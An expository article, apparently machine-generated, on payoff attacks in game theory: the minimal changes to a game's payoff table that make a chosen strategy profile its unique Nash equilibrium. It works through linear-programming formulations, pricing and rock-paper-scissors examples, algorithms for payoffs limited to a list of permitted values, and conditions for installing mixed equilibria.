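# Payoff attacks on games: how small changes to payoffs can make a chosen strategy profile the Nash equilibrium

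## Games, equilibria and the attacker's problem

In a payoff attack, an outsider changes the payoffs of a game so that the players, each acting in their own interest, adopt a combination of strategies that the outsider has chosen. The players remain free to choose among the same options, but the outsider changes what those options are worth, for example by fining one course of action or by falsifying an entry in a record that the players consult. The players may be companies, drivers choosing a road, or programs that trade on someone's behalf. The outsider exploits the fact that they respond to incentives, and the more consistently they respond, the better it can predict the effect of a given change.

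The theory of payoff attacks uses a few definitions from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do.

### Payoff tables and equilibria

A game in normal form has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff table, which lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. The players choose separately and at the same time. A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A strategy profile specifies one strategy for each player. When strategies are mixed, players compare expected payoffs.

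In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number. General-sum games do not have this restriction. *Lecture Notes for 1st Year Ph.D. Game Theory* (2009) describes zero-sum games as pure conflict and economic applications as typically mixing conflict with cooperation. John von Neumann developed the theory of two-person zero-sum games in 1928, and John Nash's work on general-sum games followed in the early 1950s.

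A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. Many games have several. A standard example is the stag hunt, which appears in Kandasamy's course slides, *General Sum Games*. Two hunters each choose to chase a stag or a hare, and catching the stag takes both of them. If both chase the stag, each receives 4. If both chase the hare, each receives 1. If only one chases the hare, that hunter receives 2 and the other receives nothing. The game has three equilibria: both chase the stag, both chase the hare, or each chases the stag with probability one third.

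Both-stag and both-hare are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. An ordinary equilibrium requires only that the deviator be no better off. The margin of an equilibrium is the smallest loss that any player suffers by deviating alone, which is 2 at both-stag and 1 at both-hare. The mixed equilibrium cannot be strict, because a player will randomise between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, so switching to either one with certainty brings no loss.

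A dominant strategy equilibrium must meet a stronger condition than a Nash equilibrium. Each player's action must be best whatever the others do, so players don't need to predict each other's behaviour. The equilibrium is strict if each player's action is always better than every alternative. The stag hunt has no dominant strategy equilibrium, because each hunter's best choice depends on what the other hunts.

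Two looser notions allow the players to coordinate. *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024) explains them using a trusted mediator, who draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and recommends to each player only that player's own part. The mediator cannot enforce the recommendations. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing it. In the stag hunt, a mediator could toss a coin and send both hunters after the stag or both after the hare. Neither hunter would want to disobey, but they could not produce this distribution by choosing independently. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. The larger sets matter for attacks on players who learn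 by repetition because, as Farina notes, players can learn a correlated equilibrium through repeated play in a way that they cannot learn a Nash equilibrium.

### Two sellers and a supplier

Suppose two sellers of the same product each choose a High or a Low price. In each cell, the first number is Seller 1's payoff and the second is Seller 2's.

| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
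| Seller 1: High | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Seller 1: Low | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Seller 2 prices High, Seller 1 earns 6 from High and 8 from Low. If Seller 2 prices Low, Seller 1 earns 1 from High and 3 from Low. Low earns Seller 1 2 more in both cases, and the table is symmetric, so the same holds for Seller 2. Low-Low is therefore a strict dominant strategy equilibrium with a margin of 2.

Low-Low is also the only equilibrium of any kind. A seller who prices High with some positive probability would earn more by shifting that probability to Low, so there is no other Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. Adding a mediator doesn't create another equilibrium either, because a seller who is sometimes told to price High would earn more by opting out and always pricing Low. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sellers would prefer High-High, where they earn 6 each, to Low-Low, where they earn 3 each, but neither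 can reach it alone.

The attacker in this example is a supplier to both sellers, and it profits when their prices are high. Its target profile, the one it wants the players to adopt, is High-High. The supplier cannot set the sellers' prices, but it can change some of the payoffs in the table. Installing the target means changing the payoffs so that the target becomes the equilibrium, usually the only one.

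### The cheapest change

With an unlimited budget the supplier's task is trivial. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, which studies an outside party that influences a game by promising payments, point out that large enough payments will bring about any outcome, and that the question worth asking is what the outcome costs. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, put the question in a general form for two-player zero-sum games and call it the game modification problem. Write R° for the original payoff table, R for the new one, and C(R, R°) for the cost of getting from one to the other. The problem is then:

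*minimise C(R, R°) over all payoff tables R in which the target profile is the only equilibrium.*

Their version also lets the attacker cap the size of the payoffs and specify a range for the value of the game, which is the first player's expected payoff at equilibrium.

*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a wider question, in which the outsider has not yet chosen a target. The outsider weighs how much it values the resulting behaviour, and how predictable that behaviour is, against the cost of the change. If it insists on a single pure profile, it can solve the fixed-target problem for every profile and then pick the one whose value most exceeds its cost, so only the fixed-target problem needs the mathematics.

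An attacker has reason to make the target the only equilibrium, because the players may otherwise settle on a different one. Suppose the supplier removes the gain from undercutting at High-High and changes nothing else. High-High becomes an equilibrium, but Low-Low remains one too, because a seller who expects the other to price Low still earns 3 from Low and 1 from High. The supplier has paid to turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and the sellers may well carry on as before. Monderer and Tennenholtz observe that the case for expecting equilibrium play at all is most open to dispute when a game has several equilibria. Wu and colleagues argue that when there is only one, it doesn't matter which method the players use to solve the game, since every sound method leads to that equilibrium.

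How hard it is to make an equilibrium unique depends on the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium is always the only one, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If (a, b) and (c, d) are both equilibria, then so is (c, b), with the same value. But if (a, b) is strict, any strategy other than a would give the first player a lower payoff against b, so c must equal a. The same argument applies to the second player. Han and colleagues show that a strict equilibrium in this setting is also the only correlated and the only coarse correlated equilibrium. A general-sum game can have more than one strict equilibrium; the stag hunt, for example, has two. For these games, Han and colleagues instead install a strict dominant strategy equilibrium, which is always unique. This can be more than the attacker needs, because some games have a unique equilibrium without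 dominant strategies, so it may require a larger change to the payoffs than necessary.

The cost function is the attacker's to specify. The most common choice is the one-time cost, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries of the payoff table:

*C(R, R°) = Σ |Rᵢ(a) − R°ᵢ(a)|, summed over every player i and every combination of actions a.*

This is the L1 distance. In a zero-sum game each cell holds a single number, so the sum has one term per cell. Wu and colleagues interpret the distance as the effort of changing entries in a published table, whether or not anyone plays those cells. Other measures count only the payments made when the game is played, and they can rank the same changes differently.

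An example in the appendix to their paper illustrates the measure. Two companies bottle water from one spring, and each can either pollute it or avoid doing so. SpringRow has a filter that can handle pollution from one company but not from both, and SpringCol has no filter. SpringRow therefore gains a market advantage of 1 when exactly one company pollutes, and otherwise neither has an advantage. At the only equilibrium, each company pollutes half the time, SpringRow for profit and SpringCol in self-defence. A government that wants neither to pollute could fine any company that pollutes alone and give the money to its rival. A fine of size ε changes two entries by ε each, at a one-time cost of 2ε. Half of that cost is unnecessary, because SpringCol already has no reason to pollute while SpringRow keeps the water clean. Fining only SpringRow achieves the same result at a cost of ε.

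The fine has to exceed 1, the amount that SpringRow would gain by polluting. Because there is no smallest number above 1, there is no cheapest change, but the government can bring the cost as close to 1 as it likes. In practice, it can fix a small margin in advance. With a margin of 0.01, the program that Wu and colleagues supply returns a cost of 1.01. This solution treats the companies unequally, since it fines SpringRow for polluting but not the other company. Fairness would require a further constraint.

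### What the attacker must be able to count on

This formulation assumes that the players are rational, meaning that they find the equilibrium of the payoff table they are given and play it. A seller who ignores small differences in profit will not react if the target strategy is only slightly more profitable. Monderer and Tennenholtz make only the weaker assumption that no player uses a dominated strategy, one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. A cautious attacker therefore has good reason to make the target strategies dominant, even when making them a plain equilibrium would take smaller payoff changes.

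The players must also see the altered payoffs. Wu and colleagues assume that each player receives the exact new table. If the players had to estimate it from noisy data, the attacker generally could not make a mixed target the equilibrium, because the tables consistent with the data would not all have the same mixed equilibrium. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, instead study players who never see a table and observe only their own loss in each round.

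The attacker knows the original payoffs. How much this knowledge matters depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker that can overwrite every entry could make its target profile the equilibrium without knowing the original payoffs, and would need them only to keep the change small. But a supplier that can only add rebates to profits it does not observe cannot tell whether a given rebate outweighs the gain from undercutting.

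Finally, the attacker moves first and commits. Han and colleagues give their outsider full commitment power and forbid it to adapt the rules once play has begun, which is why they do not treat it as another player. In Ma and colleagues' model, the outsider may announce a new game every round, but it still fixes the payoffs before the players act. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the outsider has power only because the players believe its commitment to pay, and it must be able to observe their actions to know what it owes.

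These assumptions also distinguish the game modification problem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules, such as those of an auction, for participants whose preferences the designer does not know. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and much of the theory concerns how to make honest bids worthwhile. In the game modification problem, nobody holds private information of this kind. But the outsider has less freedom than a mechanism designer, because it can change only the payoffs, not the players or their actions. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of a network manager who cannot simply rewrite the communication protocol. Han and colleagues add that many mechanisms rely on participants who are indifferent between two actions to choose the one the designer wants, which an outsider who needs a unique equilibrium cannot do.

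### Designers and attackers

Much of this literature has benevolent uses in mind, in which case the outsider is usually called a designer. A road toll, for example, changes what each route is worth to each driver in order to spread traffic. In the volunteer's dilemma, some players free-ride on the others at every pure equilibrium. Ma and colleagues redesign the game so that everyone volunteers, and suggest using taxes or subsidies where money is involved. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which a planner adds incentives to make a socially optimal profile an equilibrium. A designer may also change the payoffs to make a game fair without changing how people play at equilibrium. In a simplified form of the hand game two-finger Morra, the first player loses an average of a twelfth of a point per round under equilibrium play. Wu and colleagues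 made the game fair by changing three of its four payoff entries, none by more than about 0.14, while keeping the equilibrium strategies the same.

The malicious uses need no new mathematics. The method that removes an unfair advantage also lets an attacker tilt the value of a game towards a favoured player, and Han and colleagues note that an intruder who hacks the payoffs is in the same position as their new administrator. It can also be hard to tell an attacker from a benefactor. The supplier in the two-seller example would double both sellers' profits, from 3 to 6, so it counts as a benefactor by the usual test of the players' welfare. That test leaves out the customers who pay the higher price, because they are not players in the game.

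## Installing a pure strategy profile

Checking whether a pure target profile, such as High-High, is an equilibrium only requires comparing pairs of entries in the payoff table. These comparisons are linear in the payoffs, so an attacker can find the smallest change with standard software, though mixed targets need a different method.

### The equilibrium conditions as a linear program

In a two-player zero-sum game, let R(i, j) be the amount that the second player pays the first when they choose actions i and j. The target (a, b) is a strict equilibrium if

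*R(i, b) < R(a, b) < R(a, j) for every i other than a and every j other than b.*

The left-hand inequality means that the first player would receive less by switching from a, and the right-hand one means that the second player would lose more by switching from b. The target entry must therefore be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. These conditions involve only that row and column, so in a game with ten actions per player, the attacker can leave 81 of the 100 entries unchanged.

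In a general-sum game each player has separate payoffs, and the condition becomes

*Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > Rᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action x other than aᵢ,*

where a₋ᵢ stands for the target actions of all the other players.

These inequalities are linear in the payoffs. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and solvers can do this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker's problem needs two adjustments to fit this format. The first is needed because the one-time cost contains absolute values, which are not linear. *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* (Eshoa and Zomorrodi, 2024) writes each new payoff as the old one plus an increase minus a decrease, both nonnegative, and minimises the sum of all increases and decreases. An optimal solution never raises and lowers the same entry, so this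 sum equals the one-time cost.

The other difficulty is that a linear program cannot handle strict inequalities. The usual remedy is to demand a small margin ι:

*R(i, b) + ι ≤ R(a, b) ≤ R(a, j) − ι.*

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* that the tables meeting these conditions form a polytope, a region with flat faces, and that the smallest attack moves the original table to the nearest point in it. Their attacker falsifies the records from which players learn the game. When the players trust those records and each table entry appears in them once, this is equivalent to editing the table directly.

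One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The target is for both players to choose Rock. In the original game, either player would do better by switching to Paper. To make switching worse by a margin of at least 0.01, the program lowers the first player's payoff for Paper against Rock from 1 to −0.01. It also raises the first player's payoff for Rock against Paper from −1 to 0.01, so that the second player loses by switching too. These changes total 2.02. A cruder attack, which sets the rest of the target's row to 1 and the rest of its column to −1, also works, but its changes total 4.

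*Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding program for general-sum games. It also examines how large the margin can be when every payoff must lie between −B and B. The limit is 2B, because the designer can set the target's payoffs to B and all others to −B. In a zero-sum game the limit is B, because the target entry must lie between the entries of its column and those of its row. Such programs can also handle costs other than the one-time cost. In their work on game modification, Wu and colleagues show that any piecewise-linear cost leads to a linear program.

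### What High-High costs

In the two-seller game, High-High pays each seller 6, Low-Low pays each 3, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 8 and leaves the other with 1. The eight payoffs form four comparisons, because each seller compares High with Low once for each price the rival might set. Low is better by 2 in all four. No payoff belongs to more than one comparison, so the supplier must pay for each reversal separately. Each reversal costs more than 2, because the difference between the two payoffs has to shift by more than 2 and the supplier's changes must add up to at least that shift, whichever payoff it alters.

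| Aim | Comparisons to reverse | Cost must exceed | Cost with a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make High-High a strict equilibrium | 2 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Make High-High the only equilibrium | 3 | 6 | 6.03 |
| Make High dominant for both sellers | 4 | 8 | 8.04 |

To make High-High a strict equilibrium, the supplier only has to make pricing High better for each seller than undercutting when the other prices High. It could do this by reducing the payoff for undercutting from 8 to 5.99. Low-Low would also remain an equilibrium.

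To remove Low-Low, the supplier needs to give just one of the sellers a reason to leave it. Suppose it raises Seller 2's payoff for pricing High against a Low price from 1 to 3.01. The table is then:

| | Seller 2: High | Seller 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: High | 6, 6 | 1, 5.99 |
| Seller 1: Low | 5.99, 3.01 | 3, 3 |

Seller 2 now does better with High whatever Seller 1 does. Seller 1's best price still depends on Seller 2's, but it is High when Seller 2 prices High. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because Seller 2 never has a reason to price Low. Including the margin, the three changes cost 6.03. No cheaper set of changes would work, because the supplier has to reverse both comparisons at High-High and at least one at Low-Low.

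The supplier can bring the cost arbitrarily close to 4, 6 or 8 but cannot reach these limits, which mathematicians call infima. As with the government's fine, which had to exceed 1, the equilibrium would not be strict at the limit. At a cost of 4, for example, undercutting would pay 6, the same as High-High. Once the supplier fixes a margin of ι, a cheapest table exists, and the three costs are 4 + 2ι, 6 + 3ι and 8 + 4ι.

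A very small margin keeps the cost down but makes the attack fragile. In the table above, Seller 1 gains only 0.01 from pricing High if Seller 2 does the same, and loses 2 if Seller 2 prices Low. Seller 1 will therefore prefer Low if it thinks the chance of Seller 2 pricing Low is above about 0.5%. The supplier could raise that threshold to one third by widening Seller 1's margin at High-High to 1, for a total cost of 7.02. If High were dominant for both sellers, neither seller's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. McMahan and colleagues recommend larger margins for a related reason. Some players accept any strategy whose payoff is within some tolerance of the best available, so the margin must be larger than that tolerance to hold them to the target.

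They also suggest that a designer can avoid paying for uniqueness by publishing the new payoffs together with a recommendation to play the target. The players can check that the target is a strict equilibrium, so anyone who expects the others to follow the recommendation will follow it too. In the two-seller game, this would save the supplier about 2. But it depends on each seller expecting the other to follow the recommendation, and it is of little use to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

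### Removing the old equilibrium

Eshoa and Zomorrodi study a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the two-seller game. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −4. They look for the smallest change that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium and stops mutual defection from being one. They leave the payoffs for mutual defection unchanged because they assume that rewarding the alternatives is easier in practice.

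With a margin of 0.01, their program finds eight solutions. For each player, the designer can make cooperation the better reply to cooperation by raising the payoff for mutual cooperation or by lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The designer can then stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium by raising either player's payoff for cooperating against a defector. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 combinations, each of which changes the payoffs by a total of 3.03.

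Removing an equilibrium is harder to formulate than installing one. At least one player must gain by deviating, but it does not matter which, and a linear program cannot express this either-or condition. Eshoa and Zomorrodi therefore add variables that can only be 0 or 1 to record which player gains by deviating. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which can take far longer to solve in the worst case. But in their tests on random two-player games with up to a million cells, the median solving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Each game had one equilibrium to install and one to remove, and the authors do not expect the pattern to hold with very many equilibria to install or remove.

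Making the target an equilibrium sometimes eliminates the old equilibria without further payoff changes. The same study includes a snowdrift game with two pure equilibria, in each of which one player cooperates and the other defects. Each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Raising both players' payoffs for mutual cooperation to 5.01 makes it an equilibrium and eliminates the other two, because the defector in each would now rather cooperate. In general, if the target is a strict equilibrium, no profile that differs from it in only one player's action can be an equilibrium. In the two-seller game, removing Low-Low requires further payoff changes because it differs from High-High in both players' actions.

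The method deals only with pure equilibria, so a mixed one can remain. Suppose two players each have actions A, B and C. Both receive 1 if they both choose A. If neither chooses A, they play a matching game in which one player wins 2 when the actions match, the other wins 2 when they differ, and the loser gets 0. All other cells pay 0. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose A. But there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses B or C with equal probability. Each then has an expected payoff of 1 and would get 0 by switching to A. An attacker who checked only the pure profiles would wrongly conclude that A-A was the only equilibrium.

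### When strictness is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker does not have to search for other equilibria, because a strict pure Nash equilibrium is the game's only Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. The interchangeability of equilibrium strategies proves uniqueness only for Nash equilibria, but another short argument proves it for all three kinds.

Suppose that (a, b) is strict and gives the first player v. Let E be the first player's expected payoff in any coarse correlated equilibrium. The target entry is the smallest in its row, so the first player could get at least v by committing to a. This commitment cannot be profitable in a coarse correlated equilibrium, so E is at least v. Likewise, the second player could hold the first player's payoff to at most v by committing to b, so E is at most v, and therefore E = v. If the second player sometimes chose an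 action other than b, the first player would get strictly more than v by committing to a, which contradicts the equilibrium condition. By the same reasoning, the first player always chooses a, so all the probability is on (a, b). Every Nash and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one, so there is no other equilibrium of any of these kinds.

In the data-poisoning paper, Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a pure profile is the unique Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game only if it is strict. Making the profile strict in such a game therefore never requires larger payoff changes than making it the unique equilibrium.

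The proof relies on the payoff the second player can secure limiting what the first player can get. General-sum games have no such limit, so High-High and Low-Low are both strict equilibria after the supplier spends 4.02. Researchers instead install strict dominant strategy equilibria, which are unique even among coarse correlated equilibria because a player who sometimes chose another action would gain by always playing the dominant one.

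Han and colleagues give an example in which a profile is the only equilibrium even though one of its actions is not strictly dominant, so an attacker doesn't always need dominance. In their two-by-two game, the column player always prefers Left. If the column player chooses Left, the row player gets 1 from Top and 0 from Bottom. If the column player chooses Right, the row player gets 0 from either. Top-Left is the only equilibrium, but Top is not strictly dominant because it ties with Bottom when the column player chooses Right. In the two-seller game, requiring dominance raises the limit from 6 to 8.

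There are still good reasons to use dominance. Han and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a general-sum game has a unique Nash equilibrium, whereas dominance can be written as linear inequalities. Dominance requires more inequalities than a strict equilibrium does (180 rather than 18 in a two-player game with ten actions each), but a linear program can handle them. Wu (2024) argues in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* that the attacker needs a target that players with limited computation and communication can reach, because a Nash equilibrium can be hard to compute and a coarse correlated equilibrium requires coordination.

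Experimental figures on the cost of installing dominant strategies need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one that installs dominant strategies, using a version of matching pennies, a zero-sum game. They drew the first player's payoff at random, between 0 and 1 when the two actions matched and between −1 and 0 when they differed. The target was for both players to choose Heads. The average attack cost was 1.06 for their attack and 2.06 for the dominance attack in the smallest data sets, and 99.47 and 198.38 in the largest.

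The doubling probably comes more from how the two methods count changes than from dominance itself. In the average table, the first player gets 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch. Raising the single entry for Heads against Tails from −0.5 to 0.51, a change of 1.01, makes Heads dominant for both players. A method designed for general-sum games alters each player's payoffs separately, so it counts two changes. In the two-seller game, however, the players' payoffs are separate to begin with, and dominance does require a larger total change.

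### Payoffs from a fixed list

In many games, payoffs can take only certain values. A match ends in a win, a draw or a loss, a teacher awards one of a few grades, and an employer may pay wages in whole units. A linear program can return values that such a game does not allow, and rounding them can undo the attack. If the two sellers could earn only whole amounts, the 5.99 in the supplier's table would round to 6, and High-High would no longer be a strict equilibrium.

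In a chapter of Wu's dissertation, Wu, Ma and Zhu already considered redesigned games whose payoffs are limited to the game's natural values, such as −1, 0 and 1 in rock-paper-scissors. A June 2026 paper by Han and colleagues focuses on this restriction, requiring every entry of the new table to come from a given list of permitted values. This also makes a falsified entry harder to notice. The restriction solves the problem of the missing minimum because it leaves only finitely many possible tables. If any of them installs the target, at least one does so with the smallest change to the payoffs.

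Whether a target can be installed at all depends only on the length of the list, provided that each player has at least two actions. In a zero-sum game the attacker needs three values. The target entry must be greater than the others in its column and smaller than the others in its row, which takes a low, a middle and a high value. Three are also enough. The attacker puts the middle value at the target, the high value in the rest of its row, the low value in the rest of its column, and any permitted value everywhere else:

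| | Target action b | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Target action a | middle | high |
| Any other action | low | middle |

If payoffs can take only three values, the target profile's payoff must be the middle one. A strict pure equilibrium of a win-draw-loss game is therefore always a draw. To make Rock against Paper the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, an attacker limited to these three results would have to turn that outcome into a draw. The restriction also forces larger changes. Installing Rock-Rock requires changing the payoffs by a total of 4 when the entries must be −1, 0 or 1, compared with 2.02 when they can take any value.

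In a general-sum game with any number of players, two payoff values are enough to install a pure strategy profile. The attacker gives each player the higher value for choosing their target action and the lower value for any other action, whatever the other players do. Each player's target action is then strictly dominant. One value is not enough, because a strict preference requires two different payoffs. General-sum games need fewer values than zero-sum games because each player has a separate payoff, so all of them can receive the higher value at the target profile.

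### How A-Zero finds the cheapest table

For zero-sum games, Han and colleagues provide an algorithm called A-Zero. Every equilibrium condition compares the target entry of the payoff matrix with one other entry, so once the target entry's value is fixed, the algorithm can choose the best value for each remaining entry independently.

No condition applies to entries outside the target's row and column, so A-Zero replaces each with the nearest permitted value. It then tries every permitted value for the target entry. For each one, every other entry in the target's column takes its own nearest permitted value if that is below the target's. Otherwise, it takes the permitted value immediately below the target's, because any lower value would be further from the original. The other entries in the target's row follow the same rule, with "above" in place of "below". A-Zero then adds up the changes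 for each possible target value and keeps the table with the smallest total change.

In the paper's example of the procedure, the original table has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. The permitted values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the target is the top-left entry. The bottom-right entry is unconstrained and stays at 0.

| Value at the target | Bottom-left, which must be lower | Top-right, which must be higher | Total cost |
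|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no value available | 2 | impossible |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | no value available | impossible |

Two attacks are optimal, each with a cost of 1. One lowers the bottom-left entry to −1, and the other raises the target entry to 1. Wu and colleagues observe in their work on game modification that an attacker who also pays every time the game is played would prefer to leave the target's payoff unchanged. Without the list of permitted values, either attack would cost almost nothing, because the top-left entry is already an equilibrium and only a tie with the bottom-left entry keeps it from being strict. Raising the top-left entry to 0.01 would break the tie.

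Recalculating every entry for each possible target value would be slow when the list is long. A-Zero instead starts with the highest target value and works downwards, counting the column entries it has had to lower. Suppose the permitted values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the other entries in the target's column are 9, 9 and 4. With 10 at the target, none of them has to change. With 9 at the target, both nines must drop to 8, a total change of 2. Each further step down adds another 2 until the target reaches 4, when the third entry must also drop and each step adds 3. The algorithm can therefore update the total for all the entries that are already dropping with one multiplication, instead of working through them again. It treats the target's row in the same way, with the signs reversed.

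If the table has N cells and the list has m values, A-Zero's running time grows in proportion to (m + N) log m, because it sorts the list and then searches it for the value nearest to each entry. An outsider who has not chosen a target can run A-Zero once for every cell, which multiplies the time by N.

Han and colleagues tested A-Zero against integer programming, a general method for optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. They generated random six-by-six games with random targets, drawing the payoffs and ten permitted values from the range −10 to 10. The integer program uses a yes-or-no variable for each permitted value in each cell, or 360 in total. In every trial the two methods found the same cost to within 10⁻⁷, and the authors attribute the difference to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They also listed all the Nash equilibria of the modified games, including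 mixed ones, and found only the target each time. Since the paper proves that A-Zero is correct, these trials mainly check the code. In separate timing tests on larger tables, the running time grew as the formula predicts.

### A-General and the price of dominance

A-General, the algorithm for general-sum games, installs a strict dominant strategy equilibrium. For each player and each combination of the other players' actions, it must make the player's payoff from the target action higher than the payoff from any other action. This is the column half of the problem that A-Zero solves, and A-General uses the same downward sweep. Each payoff belongs to only one of these cases, so the algorithm can solve them separately and add up the costs.

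The two-seller game has four such situations. Suppose the supplier may set payoffs only to whole numbers from 1 to 8. When Seller 2 prices High, Seller 1 earns 6 from High and 8 from Low. The supplier can change this pair to 6 and 5, to 7 and 6, or to 8 and 7, and each option costs 3. Changing the payoffs in the other three situations also costs 3 each, so making High dominant for both sellers costs 12. Restricting payoffs to whole numbers has the same effect as a margin of 1, which raises the earlier figures of just over 4, 6 and 8 to exactly 6, 9 and 12.

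With n players, A-General's running time grows in proportion to (m + nN) log m, plus m for every situation the algorithm has to consider. This increases exponentially with the number of players, but so does the size of the payoff table. A game with ten players and two actions per player has a table of 1,024 cells and 10,240 payoffs, and any algorithm that outputs a complete new table must at least write them all down.

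Han and colleagues prove that A-General finds the cheapest table in which the target is strictly dominant, but they do not claim that it finds the cheapest table in which the target is merely the only equilibrium. With whole-number payoffs, a supplier who used A-General would pay 12, but could make the target the only equilibrium for 9. In the cheaper table, however, Seller 1 would have to predict what Seller 2 would do.

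## Installing a mixed or correlated strategy

A designer may want players to randomise because this can keep every action in use, such as every road or advertising slot. Wu and colleagues add that a board game is more entertaining when players vary their moves. They also note that people may fail to find an equilibrium with awkward probabilities, so a designer might replace it with one in which every action is equally likely.

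An attacker may want a mixed target because it is harder to notice. In a zero-sum table, a pure equilibrium requires an entry that is both the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. With ten actions per player and independent random payoffs, the chance that such an entry exists is about 1 in 9,200. Players who solve a large table and find that they should always choose the same action may therefore suspect tampering. A mixed target has less of an advantage in games such as the two sellers', where a pure equilibrium is normal.

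The methods for pure targets make the target a strict equilibrium, so they cannot install a mixed profile. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because players randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff. In a zero-sum game, however, an attacker can often make a mixed profile the only equilibrium.

### When a mixed profile is the only equilibrium

Let pᵢ be the probability that the first player chooses action i under the target profile, and qⱼ the probability that the second player chooses action j. Let I and J be the supports of p and q, and let v be the value of the game. Wu and colleagues give conditions that hold exactly when (p, q) is the only Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum table R.

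All the actions in a player's support must do equally well against the other player's target strategy:

*Σⱼ R(i, j) qⱼ = v for every i in I, and Σᵢ pᵢ R(i, j) = v for every j in J.*

Actions outside the support must do strictly worse:

*Σⱼ R(i, j) qⱼ < v for every i outside I, and Σᵢ pᵢ R(i, j) > v for every j outside J.*

The last inequality is reversed because the second player pays R. If the inequalities allowed ties, these conditions would only mean that (p, q) is an equilibrium.

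The remaining condition concerns the block of payoffs in which both players stay within their supports. With a column of −1s added to its right, a row of 1s below it and a 0 in the corner, this block must form an invertible matrix, meaning that the matrix is square and a system of linear equations with these coefficients has exactly one solution. For a block with a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, the condition is that a + d differs from b + c. A table of zeros fails this test, and because every action ties with every other, any profile is an equilibrium.

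The proof that these conditions are sufficient uses linear programming. The first player's equilibrium strategies solve a program that maximises the payoff this player can guarantee. The second player's equilibrium strategies solve the dual program, which minimises the most this player can lose. Both programs have the optimal value v.

Suppose that a table meets the conditions but has another equilibrium, (r, s). Because equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, (r, q) and (p, s) are also equilibria. Any action outside I earns less than v against q, so r uses only actions in I. By the same argument, s uses only actions in J. No action earns more than v against s, and p, which uses every action in I, averages v against s, so every action in I earns exactly v against s. These equations and the requirement that the probabilities in s sum to 1 form a linear system whose matrix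 is the bordered matrix. The system has only one solution, and q is a solution, so s = q. Similarly, r = p.

Conversely, suppose (p, q) is the only equilibrium. A result by Goldman and Tucker implies that any action that earns the value of the game must be in the support, so actions outside the support do strictly worse. If the bordered matrix were not invertible, one of the players could move probability between supported actions without changing what any of the other player's supported actions earn. If the shift were small enough, actions outside the support would still do worse, so there would be a second equilibrium, which contradicts uniqueness.

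### Which mixed profiles an attacker can install

The bordered matrix has |I| + 1 rows and |J| + 1 columns, so it is square only if the two supports are the same size. In the bottled-water game, for example, the government could not install a unique equilibrium in which SpringRow never pollutes and SpringCol pollutes half the time. SpringCol would have to be indifferent between its two actions. It could therefore pollute slightly more often without giving SpringRow a reason to change its strategy, and the result would be a second equilibrium.

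If all payoffs must lie between −b and b, a unique equilibrium also requires the value to lie strictly between these bounds. A value of b would require every payoff that the players reach to equal b. If the target were mixed, the players' actions would then tie whatever the probabilities, and the equilibrium would not be unique. If the target were pure, the second player's other actions would be worse for that player only if they gave the first player more than b, which the bound rules out.

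Wu and colleagues prove that nothing else stands in the way. If the supports are the same size and the attacker's range of acceptable values includes one strictly between the bounds, some table has the target as its only equilibrium. The proof constructs one, which they call the extended rock-paper-scissors game. Suppose each support has k actions, numbered from 0 to k − 1 and arranged in a circle. If the first player chooses i, the payoffs are as follows:

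*−c/(pᵢqⱼ) if j is the next action on the circle, c/(pᵢqⱼ) if j is the one after that, and 0 for any other j in the support.*

If only one player plays an action outside the support, that player loses 1 to the other. The payoff is 0 if both do. The constant c keeps all payoffs between −1 and 1. For a pure target, the payoff at the target is 0.

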